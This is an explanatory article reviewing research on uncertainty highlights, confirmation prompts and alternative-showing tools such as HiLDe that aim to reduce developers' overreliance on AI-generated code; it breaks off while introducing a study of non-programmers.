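# Uncertainty Prompts and Visible Limitation Signals in AI Coding Assistants

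## How developers accept AI-written code, and what a warning could change

AI coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor, are programs that write and change software on request. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on huge quantities of text and code. The assistant proposes code, and in most settings a developer still decides whether it goes into the software. The acceptance point is the moment when the developer makes that decision by keeping, editing or rejecting a suggestion, merging a change, or approving an action.

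Weak code and strong code usually look alike when a developer decides whether to accept them. Both have the same tidy formatting and often come with equally confident explanations. To help, designers can have the assistant show where its output may be wrong, or have it make the developer stop and judge whether a change is safe. Neither approach is sure to work, since people can ignore a display and click through a question.

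Deciding whether to accept AI-written code takes up a growing part of a developer's job. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 76 developers, most of them from university courses, label recordings of their own programming sessions. Those who worked with AI gave more of their attention to creating code and to evaluating and verifying the results than those who worked without it. The researchers put people who rarely or never used AI for programming in the group without it, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the tool.

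### Three acceptance points

The simplest way to accept AI-written code is through an inline completion. When a developer pauses while typing in a code editor, grey text appears after the cursor, suggesting the rest of the line or a whole function. Pressing one key, usually Tab, turns the suggestion into ordinary code, and continuing to type dismisses it. The grey means only that the text is not yet part of the file. All of the suggestion is the same shade, so the developer can't tell which parts the assistant was unsure about.

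For larger requests, the assistant shows its changes as a diff, a comparison of the files before and after. Deleted lines typically appear in red and new lines in green, with buttons to keep or undo each edit. Developers see the same view when a change arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge edits into a project's shared code. The colours don't show how important a change is, so a reworded comment and a rewritten password check get the same green. Omissions are also hard to spot in a diff. If the assistant changed a function in one file but missed a second file that depends on it, the second file may not appear at all.

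Coding agents edit files and run commands over many steps, and at some of those steps they stop for the developer's approval. For example, before running `python migrate.py`, an agent may let the developer approve the command once, approve all such commands from now on, or refuse. The developer sees the text of the command, but its effects depend on what `migrate.py` contains and which database it connects to. Timing also matters more than it does with code completions, because a developer can delete a bad completion a minute later but may be unable to restore a table that a command has wiped. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) found that 66% of AI users reported using coding agents.

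### Why fluent code carries no mark of doubt

A language model generates code one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model processes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around the model then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the updated text.

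Suppose a developer types `timeout =` and the model assigns a probability of 40% to `30`, 35% to `60` and 25% to other values (these numbers are invented). The software picks `30`, and the editor displays `timeout = 30` without showing that `60` was almost as likely. A line such as `import os` looks no different, even though the model may have assigned 99% to each token. The system briefly holds a record of something like uncertainty, but the ordinary interface discards it.

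A token's generation probability, the probability the model gave it when producing it, measures how likely the token was as a continuation of the text, not whether the program will work. A common mistake can have a high generation probability because many programmers have made it, and a good variable name can have a low one because five other names would have served. The interface should therefore not necessarily display those numbers as they are. For any figure an assistant displays, it matters whether the figure is calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 80% turn out right about 80% of the time.

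The basic cycle also doesn't include running the code. Coding agents often run tests afterwards and fix what fails, but this can only remove faults that the tests exercise.

The polished look of AI-written code makes the problem worse. Syntax, indentation and naming habits are among the most regular features of the code that models learn from, so models reproduce them well even where the logic is wrong. A rushed human author often leaves a half-finished function, an odd name or a note to come back later. Reviewers can use these as hints about where to look, but AI-written code tends not to have them.

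In a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 61% of developers agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, according to ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. Engineering leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's for clean structure and few obvious bugs, yet production incidents had climbed over the past year. Both companies profit from worry about unreliable code, and neither result separates the effect of polished-looking code from other causes. Still, the New Relic pattern is what one would expect if reviewers were judging code by its appearance.

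### How far developers trust and check the code

Most developers already know that the code may be wrong. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48.0% of 14,304 respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, which was the most common answer. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important work decisions, and 12.3% did not trust it for most work tasks. The three acceptance points differ greatly in how easily developers can verify the code. A developer can check a one-line completion at a glance but may need an afternoon to check a diff across forty files.

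The result can't be compared with the previous year's, although Stack Overflow presents it as a leap from 31% with some trust to more than 87%. The earlier question was about trust in the accuracy of AI output. The new one offered conditional answers such as "for low-risk work tasks only", all of which Stack Overflow counted as trust. Respondents also choose to take part, as Our World in Data notes, and are not a random sample of developers.

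Developers who distrust AI-generated code don't always check it. The Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers found that 96% did not fully trust such code to be functionally correct, while 48% always checked it before committing it (recording the change in the project's history), according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). ITPro's headline overstated this result by reporting that nearly half of developers "don't check", since a developer who checks nine changes in ten also falls outside the 48%.

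Manual review may also be less thorough than it sounds. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, run by the publisher LeadDev and sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. But 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes tests. The 68% who said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny matter most for the design of warnings, because they suggest that reviewers are already suspicious in general but lack a way to direct that suspicion.

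Records of actual behaviour would be better evidence than surveys, but they are hard to interpret. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined public projects on GitHub. Among merged pull requests written by agents, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the rate for human-written ones. This drop is not clear evidence of growing care, because in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. The researchers found that whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work. A reviewer's name on a pull request is also weak evidence of how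 closely anyone read it.

### Signals, prompts and disclaimers

A limitation signal is information about where output may be wrong. It might be a coloured background behind one expression, a score beside a function, or a sentence of doubt about a particular assumption. It counts as a signal because it varies with the output. The developer can take it in at a glance and just as easily ignore it.

An uncertainty prompt requires the developer to answer a question, give a reason, or at least dismiss a box before continuing. A coding agent's request for permission to run `migrate.py` is one example. Prompts are harder to overlook than signals, but they interrupt everyone, including developers who have already read the code carefully. They can also become less effective through habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated warning.

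A prompt can ask for confirmation without giving any information about the code, as when an assistant asks "Are you sure?" before every edit. A prompt can also be combined with a limitation signal, for instance when an assistant asks for confirmation only where the estimated risk is high. It is then hard to tell whether the prompt or the signal affected the developer's decision. A fair test would compare prompts on risky edits with the same number of prompts on randomly chosen edits.

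Most chat assistants already display a fixed disclaimer near the text box that AI can make mistakes. It is not a signal in the sense used here, because it is the same whether the code is correct or badly wrong and so cannot help developers tell the difference. Nor is it a prompt, because it does not require a response. At most it can make developers warier of all AI-written code, and the survey answers suggest that such general wariness is already widespread.

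### What a test has to measure

These designs are meant to reduce overreliance, which means accepting wrong output because the assistant produced it. The number of faulty suggestions that developers accept is a bad measure of overreliance on its own, because a design can bring that number to zero by frightening developers into rejecting every suggestion.

In a hypothetical case, an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty. With no warning, a developer accepts 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the faulty ones. The assistant could then add either a blanket warning on every suggestion or an informative signal that tends to mark the faulty ones.

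| | Sound accepted (of 80) | Faulty accepted (of 20) | Gap between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 (90%) | 16 (80%) | 10 points |
| Blanket warning | 56 (70%) | 12 (60%) | 10 points |
| Informative signal | 68 (85%) | 6 (30%) | 55 points |

The gap in the last column measures discrimination, or how much more often the developer accepts sound output than faulty output. The blanket warning lets four fewer faults through, which a study that counted only accepted faults would report as a 25% reduction. But both acceptance rates fell by 20 points, so the developer is no better at telling good code from bad and also rejects 16 more sound suggestions. The faulty share of accepted suggestions barely moved, from 16 in 88 to 12 in 68, both about 18%. The informative signal stops ten faults while losing four sound suggestions, and brings the faulty share down to 6 in 74, or 8%.

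General caution can be worthwhile. With the blanket warning, the developer rejects four sound suggestions for each fault stopped, which makes sense if a fault does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection. That may well be true in code that moves money, but it almost certainly isn't in a throwaway script. Measuring discrimination distinguishes designs that help people see faults from designs that only make them more or less cautious.

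In an experiment on overreliance, researchers must know which suggestions are faulty, which usually means planting the faults. They must also include sound suggestions, because otherwise a participant who rejects everything out of nervousness gets a perfect score. The code that remains at the end is a better measure of overreliance than the number of clicks on "accept", since developers often accept a suggestion and then repair it.

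Studies should also report how long people spend on each suggestion, both because a design may slow people down and because the extra time may explain its benefits. If a design doubles the time spent on each suggestion, decisions may improve merely because people looked for longer, and a plain delay might have worked as well. Workload, which researchers usually measure by asking participants to rate their mental effort and frustration, gives some idea of whether people could keep up the extra care through a working day instead of a one-hour session.

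How much participants like a warning is the least direct of these measures, and it's easy to give it too much weight. It matters because developers can switch off many features that annoy them, and a warning can't protect them once it's off. But participants can enjoy a display, find it reassuring, and still accept the same faulty code as before.

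## Highlighting the parts of a completion most likely to be wrong

A highlight is the smallest limitation signal an editor can add. It puts a colour behind a few characters or a wavy line under them, as spell checkers have long done, and leaves the code unchanged. If the rule for choosing what to highlight is good, a developer with time to study only three of thirty lines of AI-written code could study the three most likely to be wrong.

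The first designs used the model's own probabilities to choose which parts to highlight. For *Quality Estimation & Interpretability for Code Translation* (2020), researchers showed 11 software engineers prototypes of a tool that translated Java into Python and coloured low-confidence tokens red. The engineers in *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) saw similar highlights, and many doubted them at first. They accepted them after seeing the alternative translations, which explained why the model had not given any one translation a high probability.

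Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, studied highlighting whole lines rather than tokens. Their mock-up put a wavy underline beneath any line whose confidence fell below a threshold. They suggested that a tool could calculate this confidence by combining the line's token probabilities. In nine workshops, they showed the mock-up to 43 engineers, data scientists and researchers. Participants thought the underline would direct them to weak code, but some wanted to know whether the uncertainty concerned correctness, running time or something else. They also asked for reasons, graded colours and a way to run only the doubtful lines. Because participants only reacted to a picture, the workshops couldn't show whether the underline would change anyone's decisions.

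### Two meanings of uncertainty

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested highlights with 30 programmers employed by a large US technology company. They registered nine hypotheses in advance. Each programmer was given three short exercises from LeetCode, a site with practice problems for job interviews. Each exercise came with a completion that OpenAI's Codex model had generated in 2022, and every completion contained errors. OpenAI has since retired Codex, so the results concern an early model's mistakes.

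Every participant did all three exercises, each with a different display: no highlights, highlights based on generation probability, or highlights based on edit probability. The researchers randomised the order of the exercises and which display each one used. The code for each exercise was the same in all three displays.

In the generation-probability display, the editor highlighted every token to which Codex had given a probability below 0.694. For example, if a variable name had five equally likely options, each would have a probability of 0.2, so the editor would highlight whichever one Codex generated.

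Edit probability is the estimated chance that a programmer will have to change or delete a token. A code model doesn't produce this figure, so before the main experiment the researchers had nine other programmers repair the completions, with six working on each exercise. A token counted as edited if a programmer changed, deleted or commented out at least one of its characters, and its edit probability was the share of the six who had edited it. The display highlighted tokens that at least four of the six had edited. The researchers call this tally an edit model, though it covers only three pieces of code.

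The two thresholds highlighted almost the same amount of text across the three exercises, 205 characters by generation probability and 203 by edit probability. But most of the edit-model highlights fell in one very faulty completion, and only three fell in the other two. On those two exercises, participants with the edit model had far less highlighted text to look at, which may have helped them as much as the better placement did.

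### Where the highlights fell

The very faulty completion was for Ugly Number, an exercise in checking whether a number's only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. Codex had the right method but wrote much of the code in the style of Ruby instead of the required Python. Ruby closes a block of code with the word `end`, which is an error in Python. But `end` is likely after several lines of Ruby-style code, so the generation-probability display didn't highlight it. That display also missed the wrong function name, and it highlighted `def`, which correctly began the function. The edit-model display highlighted the obvious errors and a chunk of unnecessary code.

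The Most Common Word problem is to find the most frequent permitted word in a paragraph. The completion had two small errors. It used `List` with a capital letter, which works only if the program imports it first, and it misused the function `fromkeys`. The edit-model display marked only these two errors. The generation-probability display marked `fromkeys` but missed `List`, and it also marked a comment and a correct line that set up a list.

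Across the exercises, low generation probability tended to mark places where code can reasonably continue in several ways, such as the start of a loop, a comparison operator or a new name, whether or not the code there was wrong.

### What the highlights changed

| Average result | No highlights | Generation probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise (capped at 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
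| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unedited | n/a | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unedited | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | n/a | 2.93 | 3.92 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Participants worked fastest with the edit model. They were about a minute faster than with generation probability, which was statistically significant (p = 0.003), and 40 seconds faster than with no highlights, which was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). These differences are hard to interpret because participants who reached the ten-minute cap count as taking ten minutes, however much longer they would have needed. That happened to 70% of participants with no highlights, 70% with generation probability, and 44% with the edit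 model.

Unit tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. Pass rates were also higher with the edit model, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.145). Differences at least this large would occur about one time in seven if the displays had no effect on accuracy.

The pass rates also depend heavily on the time limit. In two exercises, everyone who finished early passed every test, so a low average there mostly means that people ran out of time. In Ugly Number, early finishers passed 100% of the tests with no highlights, 50% with the edit model and 33% with generation probability. Those groups are tiny, so the reversal may be chance. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that good highlights help people finish than that they make finished code more accurate.

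Participants also added less code with the edit model than with no highlights (p = 0.010). Adding less code is a benefit only if the final code works, since a developer who accepted a faulty completion unchanged would also add none.

The strongest evidence that highlights changed behaviour comes from the individual tokens. Participants left only 35.3% of the edit model's highlighted tokens unedited, but Vasconcelos and colleagues had chosen tokens that people tend to change, so some would have been edited anyway. When the same tokens were shown without highlights, participants left 53.5% unedited, so the highlighting seems to have lowered the share by about 18 percentage points. For tokens chosen by generation probability, the drop was only about 3 points, from 76.8% to 73.9%.

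Participants were more willing to change a highlighted token when they could see something wrong with it, and otherwise mostly left it alone. Badly placed highlights therefore did little damage to the code, but they wasted participants' attention. One participant called them "noise" and ignored them completely.

Workload did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.228). Whether participants finished seems to have mattered more. Those who finished before reaching the cap rated their workload at 35.6 on average, compared with 53.4 for those who reached it. Participants found the edit model's highlights more useful than those based on generation probability, but even the edit model's score was slightly below the neutral midpoint of 4.

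The rankings are weak evidence about the highlights because participants seem to have judged the code instead. One participant ranked generation probability first and the edit model last because the former "gave me Python code that worked". The highlights did not affect the code, and this participant had just happened to get a better completion with generation probability.

### Base 7 and the code without a highlight

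When an editor marks doubtful code, a developer may assume the rest is safe. One exercise, Base 7, allows a small test of whether this happens.

The Base 7 task was to write a function that takes a whole number and returns it in base 7, where each place is worth seven times the place to its right. The number 100 is two 49s, no 7s and two 1s, so the correct output is `202`. The Codex completion ran without syntax errors but attached an extra 0 to every output. The edit model highlighted only the `0` that caused the error, and deleting it made the code pass all the tests that participants had.

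The repaired code lacked a base case, a simple input that needs its own treatment, so it still failed on an edge case that the tests didn't cover. The missing case was probably zero. A function that divides by 7 until nothing is left finds no digits in zero, so it returns an empty answer unless the programmer handles zero separately. A highlight could not have marked this fault directly because Codex never wrote the missing code.

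Three of the nine participants with the edit model submitted code with this fault, as did three of ten with generation probability and two of eleven with no highlights. One person more or less would change any of these rates by about ten percentage points, so we can't tell from the counts whether highlights make the mistake more common. The counts also make slower groups look better, because people who were still struggling with the extra 0 when time ran out couldn't submit a solution that passed the tests but failed the edge case.

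The timing points slightly toward overreliance. Participants who made the mistake submitted after an average of 6.84 minutes with edit-model highlights, compared with 7.53 with no highlights and 9.05 with generation-probability highlights. Those with edit-model highlights may have fixed the marked character, seen the tests pass and stopped looking. But the 6.84-minute average comes from three people, and Vasconcelos and colleagues leave the question to later research.

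With the edit model's highlights, 87.1% of unmarked tokens survived, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights. This difference is not good evidence that people scrutinised unmarked code less, because the 79.3% includes the error-prone tokens.

A rough correction starts from overall survival with the edit model, which was 75.3%. If *h* is the share of tokens with a highlight, then 0.353*h* + 0.871(1 − *h*) = 0.753, which gives *h* ≈ 0.23. Removing that 23% from the no-highlight display, where those tokens survived 53.5% of the time, leaves a survival rate of (0.793 − 0.23 × 0.535) / 0.77 ≈ 0.87. So about 87% of the other tokens survived whether or not the error-prone ones were highlighted.

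On this estimate, the highlights led people to change marked code more, but not to change unmarked code less. The estimate doesn't account for small differences in which exercises each group did. It also can't show whether people failed to add missing code, which was the fault in Base 7. In the interviews, several participants said they had taken the lack of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct.

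Research on code review gives more reason to worry. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted faults. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from comments generated by ChatGPT. Like highlights, these comments single out some lines and leave others unmarked.

The ChatGPT comments covered 42% of the planted faults on average, but reviewers who began with them reported a median of 50% of the faults, the same as reviewers who began without them. The aided reviewers mostly stayed near the lines ChatGPT had commented on and found almost no other planted faults. Their reviews touched 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews. ChatGPT missed some serious faults, including a conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16.

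In a third set of reviews, the developers received comments that covered every planted fault, and they usually kept all the comments. Incomplete comments seem to have hurt reviews by narrowing the search roughly as much as they helped by pointing out faults. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing automated comments only after reviewers have submitted their own. An editor could similarly hold back its highlights until the developer has read the code once, though this would lose some of the speed that makes highlights attractive.

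### From three exercises to a working editor

The edit model in the experiment was close to an answer key, because six people had already repaired the same code and the display showed where they agreed. In Most Common Word, fixing the two highlighted errors was the smallest change that would make the program correct. The results therefore show what a near-ideal signal could do, and an editor that has to assess unfamiliar code would probably do worse.

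There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Sixteen of the 30 participants had never used an AI completion tool, and regular users may already have their own habits for checking code. All 30 worked for the same company and solved timed puzzles, not problems in a large project they knew. Because every completion was faulty, the experiment also couldn't measure how much time people would waste on highlights in a correct one.

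A general edit model would have to learn from many developers' past edits. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought this feasible because the makers of coding assistants already record what happens to accepted completions. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues have since built such a dataset in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), with 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers. Their findings suggest that edits are a noisy indicator of faults.

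In 21% of cases, the developer's first edit to an accepted completion was to delete it. Every token then counts as edited, and the record doesn't show which tokens, if any, were wrong. In another 10% of the recorded versions, developers adapted the code to their taste, for instance by renaming a variable. In the largest group, 56%, they changed what the code did, which could mean they were fixing a mistake or wanted something new. A model trained on all these edits would learn to highlight code that people tend to change for any reason.

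Predicting the edits was also difficult. Liang and colleagues gave language models a completion together with the developer's first edit and asked for the final version. On 15 specially written problems, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.71 out of 1. Frontier models also changed an average of 3.5 lines unnecessarily, which suggests they had trouble telling where a change was needed. A highlighter only has to find where a change is needed, which is easier than writing the correction, but it must do so before the developer has edited anything. Training smaller models on the dataset improved their predictions, but the improvement was smallest for edits that changed what the code did.

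The most serious problem is that an edit model can learn only about mistakes that people notice, which more data wouldn't fix. If nearly everyone overlooks a certain security flaw, few people will edit it, and its edit probability will stay low. The tool then wouldn't highlight the flaw, even though developers are likely to miss it. Methods that learn from failed tests, such as the one in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), don't depend on programmers noticing mistakes, but they can learn only about faults that the tests expose.

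### What a useful highlight might look like

After the exercises, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants pictures of other designs. Most disliked a single confidence score for the whole completion because it didn't show them where to look. One said they would probably throw away code with a low score and write it themselves. Almost all participants also rejected exact percentages. They didn't know what the numbers meant in practice and didn't want to stop and work it out.

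Shading was more popular, and several participants liked stronger and weaker colours because these would show them which part of a long completion to check first. Some suggested marking whole lines or blocks, because token-level colour could become distracting. Participants generally disliked highlights that updated automatically during editing and preferred a button to refresh them. Some wanted a slider to control how much the editor marked.

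The most important request was for explanations. Even with the edit model, one participant couldn't tell whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the line. This may be why the highlights got only a neutral score for usefulness even though they were well placed. The workshop participants in Sun and colleagues' research had also wanted reasons. Highlights can't cover missing code, so Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest a mark in the margin near where code may be missing.

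No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. A repeat would be worthwhile because Codex's errors were unusually easy to spot. Six programmers will readily agree that Ruby-style code doesn't belong in a Python program, but they may agree much less about a newer model's subtler mistakes, in which case the edit model would highlight less code.

Developers of new tools still use generation-time uncertainty, usually combined with other information. *TokenScope* (2026) describes a tool for inspecting and debugging generated code, which links token-level uncertainty to the program's structure. *HiLDe* (2025) describes a tool that considers both uncertainty and whether an alternative token would change the code's meaning. Microsoft's library of design examples has an entry for each kind of highlight: *Visual uncertainty highlighting* presents the edit-probability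 version from the experiment, and *Uncertainty highlighting* presents a version from a different study that marks low generation probabilities. In both, Microsoft warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

Newer designs also highlight risk in changes that span many files. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes a review tool, designed with 17 practitioners, that marks the risk of each line and file. Of 43 software professionals who rated the prototype, 63% expected it to reduce their review effort and 52% expected it to make trustworthiness easier to judge. The study reports expected rather than measured effort, and a tool could reduce effort by leading reviewers to skip unmarked lines.

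## Showing the alternatives the model considered

A highlight shows a developer where to look, but not what is wrong or what to write instead. HiLDe, an extension for the VS Code editor, attaches a list of alternatives to each highlight, with an explanation of how each one would change the code. Its name is short for "human-in-the-loop decoding". Decoding is the software's choice of tokens, and the programmer can overrule individual choices.

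### From highlight to replacement

The *HiLDe* paper follows Klaus, an invented graduate student who is writing a function to register new users on a website. The function should store each password as a hash, a scrambled string that is hard to turn back into the password. Klaus asks for a completion and gets this line:

`hashed_password = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()`

The line runs, but it's a poor way to store passwords. SHA-256 is fast, so a thief with a copy of the database can test guesses quickly. The line also lacks a salt, a random value mixed into each password so that two users with the same password get different hashes.

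HiLDe colours some tokens red, darker where the model was less certain. When Klaus clicks on the start of `sha256`, four alternative lines appear, the most likely first.

| Function in the alternative line | HiLDe's label | Gist of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `md5` | Significant | Less secure |
| `pbkdf2_hmac` | Significant | Stronger password hashing |
| `hash` | Incorrect | No such function |
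| `scrypt` | Significant | Needs a lot of memory, which slows down guessing |

The explanations matter here because the model's ranking of the alternatives doesn't reflect their quality. The top alternative is worse than the original, the third doesn't exist, and `scrypt` comes last.

Klaus hovers over `pbkdf2_hmac` and `scrypt` to read longer explanations, then clicks on `scrypt`, a better hash function than the original. HiLDe rewrites the code that follows to fit the new function and puts a blue border around the choice so that he can come back to it. The new line contains `salt=b'salt'`, which gives every user the same salt and defeats the purpose of having one. Klaus opens the alternatives for that part too and switches to random bytes.

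### How the tool picks its highlights

HiLDe uses two language models, one to write code and one to judge it. It works in five steps:

1. The completion model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, writes the suggestion. HiLDe keeps the most likely tokens at each step and their probabilities.
2. For each alternative token, the same model writes a preview that runs to the end of the line. A fragment such as `.md5` means little alone, but the preview shows what the line would become.
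3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, compares each preview with the original. It writes the explanations, labels the change significant, minor or incorrect, and scores its importance from 0 to 1.
4. HiLDe combines the importance scores with the token probabilities and highlights the tokens that come out highest.
5. If the programmer picks an alternative, the completion model writes the rest of the code ten times, and HiLDe keeps the version most similar to the original.

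HiLDe needs the importance scores because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found, the model's uncertainty alone often puts highlights in the wrong places. The usual measure of that uncertainty is entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

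Suppose the model is about to name a variable and gives four names a probability of 25% each. The entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. Suppose it then has to choose a hash function for passwords, with 90% on `sha256` and 10% on `scrypt`. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. A tool that highlighted high entropy would mark the variable name, which doesn't affect how the program runs, and skip the hash function, which affects how safe the passwords are. HiLDe had this problem in early trials. Raw entropy highlighted a large fraction of the code, which overwhelmed people, and it often missed popular library functions that were wrong for the job.

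HiLDe's remedy is a "corrected entropy". It adjusts the probabilities of the alternative tokens in proportion to the importance score and calculates entropy from the adjusted probabilities. The paper describes this in words, without a formula, and doesn't explain how the scores of several alternatives are combined into one score for the step.

As a made-up example, suppose the tool multiplied each alternative's probability by ten times its importance score, then rescaled everything to add up to 100%. If `scrypt` scored 0.9, its weight before rescaling would rise from 10% to 90%, equal to that of `sha256`, and the entropy would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. If the other variable names scored 0, they would drop out and the entropy would fall from 2 bits to 0. The tool would then highlight the hash function instead of the variable name. HiLDe's developers tuned the strength of their own correction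 until it marked only a handful of places in each completion.

Nadia Polikarpova, one of the developers, summarised the method as "token uncertainty + LLM as judge" in the slides for a talk, *co-active ai-assisted programming* (Polikarpova, 2026). The method relies heavily on the judge, a small, cheap model that decides which changes are important and indicates to the programmer which are safer. The paper doesn't report how often it is right. One completion can take hundreds of calls to the models, and a later version of *HiLDe* gives the delay as about ten times that of an ordinary completion tool.

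### The study

The HiLDe study had 18 participants: three undergraduates, thirteen graduate students and two professional software engineers. All used AI programming assistants at least a few times a week, but on average they rated their knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5.

Each participant did two tasks with HiLDe and two with a baseline assistant. Half started with HiLDe and half with the baseline. The baseline used the same completion model and offered up to five complete versions of each suggestion, without highlights or explanations. The four tasks were to store a password and a cryptographic key in a database, read a file only if it was inside a permitted folder, write random numbers to a file, and copy a name typed by a user into memory. The researchers picked tasks and prompts that were likely to make the model write insecure code. They asked participants to submit code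 they would be comfortable putting in a public repository, but didn't tell them to focus on security.

| Average result | HiLDe | Baseline | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 2.67 | 3.89 | 0.01 |
| Seconds before accepting a completion | 76.2 | 35.6 | < 0.001 |
| Seconds per task | 515 | 396 | 0.053 |
| Confidence in own solution | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Trust in AI-generated code | 3.39 | 3.72 | 0.02 |

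Participants left 31% fewer vulnerabilities in their code with HiLDe. Of the 72 solutions, 70 passed the basic tests supplied with the tasks, so the reduction wasn't due to participants giving up on difficult code. Judging by the logs, they also seem to have made deliberate choices. The researchers counted 42 occasions when someone intentionally steered the code towards a safer version, rather than accepting a suggestion that was already safe, and 71% of these repairs took place with HiLDe.

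Participants took about twice as long to accept a completion with HiLDe. The researchers interpret this as closer evaluation, and several participants said they had looked more carefully. But participants may have spent some of that time waiting for HiLDe to rewrite code after a replacement. The study also didn't compare HiLDe with a plain delay, so the slower pace alone may explain part of the benefit. The difference in total task time, about two minutes, narrowly missed statistical significance.

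Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the tools, although three participants said HiLDe could be overwhelming. Some participants lost earlier changes when HiLDe rewrote the code after a later choice. Most made the changes again, but others decided it was too much work and left the code as it was.

According to the paper, participants had a more accurate sense of their code's correctness after using HiLDe. The results support this only in the sense that participants were equally confident with both tools and the HiLDe code had fewer flaws, so their confidence in it was closer to the truth. The study doesn't show that they became better at telling which of their solutions were flawed. They were still very confident in code that contained an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities.

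The paper contradicts itself on trust. The text reports significantly higher trust in AI-generated code with HiLDe, but the printed average is lower for HiLDe (3.39) than for the baseline (3.72). Both versions of the paper contain this mismatch. Lower trust would be a natural result of seeing how many insecure options the model had ranked highly, but without the underlying data, readers can't tell whether the text or the averages are wrong.

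### Was it the signal or the safer code?

HiLDe gave participants a limitation signal, but it also gave them better code to choose from. In the password hashing task, the clearest case, the baseline suggested only unsalted SHA-256, and every baseline solution stored passwords insecurely. HiLDe's users could pick `scrypt` or `pbkdf2_hmac` from a list. Baseline users would have had to know about these functions already, look them up or ask the assistant for something safer, so the difference between the tools on this task is weak evidence of whether a highlight makes people more careful.

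The third component is the explanations, which identified the more secure option. The researchers had "slightly tuned" the judging model's prompt to bring up security decisions. They didn't tell participants that security mattered, but the tool's output indicated that it did. One participant, who didn't usually think about the security of their code, said the options left them "sort of motivated" to choose a safer one.

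The baseline may also have been weaker than the assistants developers normally use. Five participants complained that its completions were too similar to be helpful. The later version of *HiLDe* reports a temperature of 0 for the models. Temperature controls how randomly tokens are chosen, and at 0 the software normally picks the most likely token every time. If the baseline also used this setting, that would help explain why its completions were so similar, but the paper doesn't explain how it would then have produced five different ones.

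There is some evidence that offering safer code isn't enough on its own. In the task with the typed name, one participant looked through the baseline's alternatives, which included secure ways of reading the input, vaguely remembered that `scanf` was unsafe, and accepted an insecure version anyway. Seven participants found it hard to decide between the baseline's alternatives, and one said they were "kind of left in the dark" without explanations. Five took repetition as a sign of quality, concluding that if all the completions did something the same way, it was standard procedure or "the only true way to do this". A list of near-identical alternatives can therefore increase overreliance, because users may mistake repeated output from one model for independent agreement.

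These comments come from a few people, and an experiment could answer the question more directly. One group would see the highlights alone, a second would see the alternatives without explanations, and a third would see everything. For a fourth group, the assistant would silently replace insecure code whenever the judging model rated an alternative higher. If the fourth group's code were as safe as the third's, there would be little reason to involve the developer in choices like the password hash, where one option is plainly better. Showing alternatives would then be useful mainly for choices that depend on what the developer wants, such as whether a function should print an error message or raise an exception.

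The study also used tasks chosen to produce flaws and measured only the flaws that remained. It can't show how often HiLDe would lead people to replace code that was already fine, so it doesn't measure discrimination.

The closest published test of alternatives on their own seems to come from outside programming. For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), Virk and Liu asked 18 marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI-generated analyses of sales data. Participants read plain-language explanations instead of code. Four explanations were broken into clear steps, and the other four also gave two alternative methods for each step, so the versions differed only in the alternatives.

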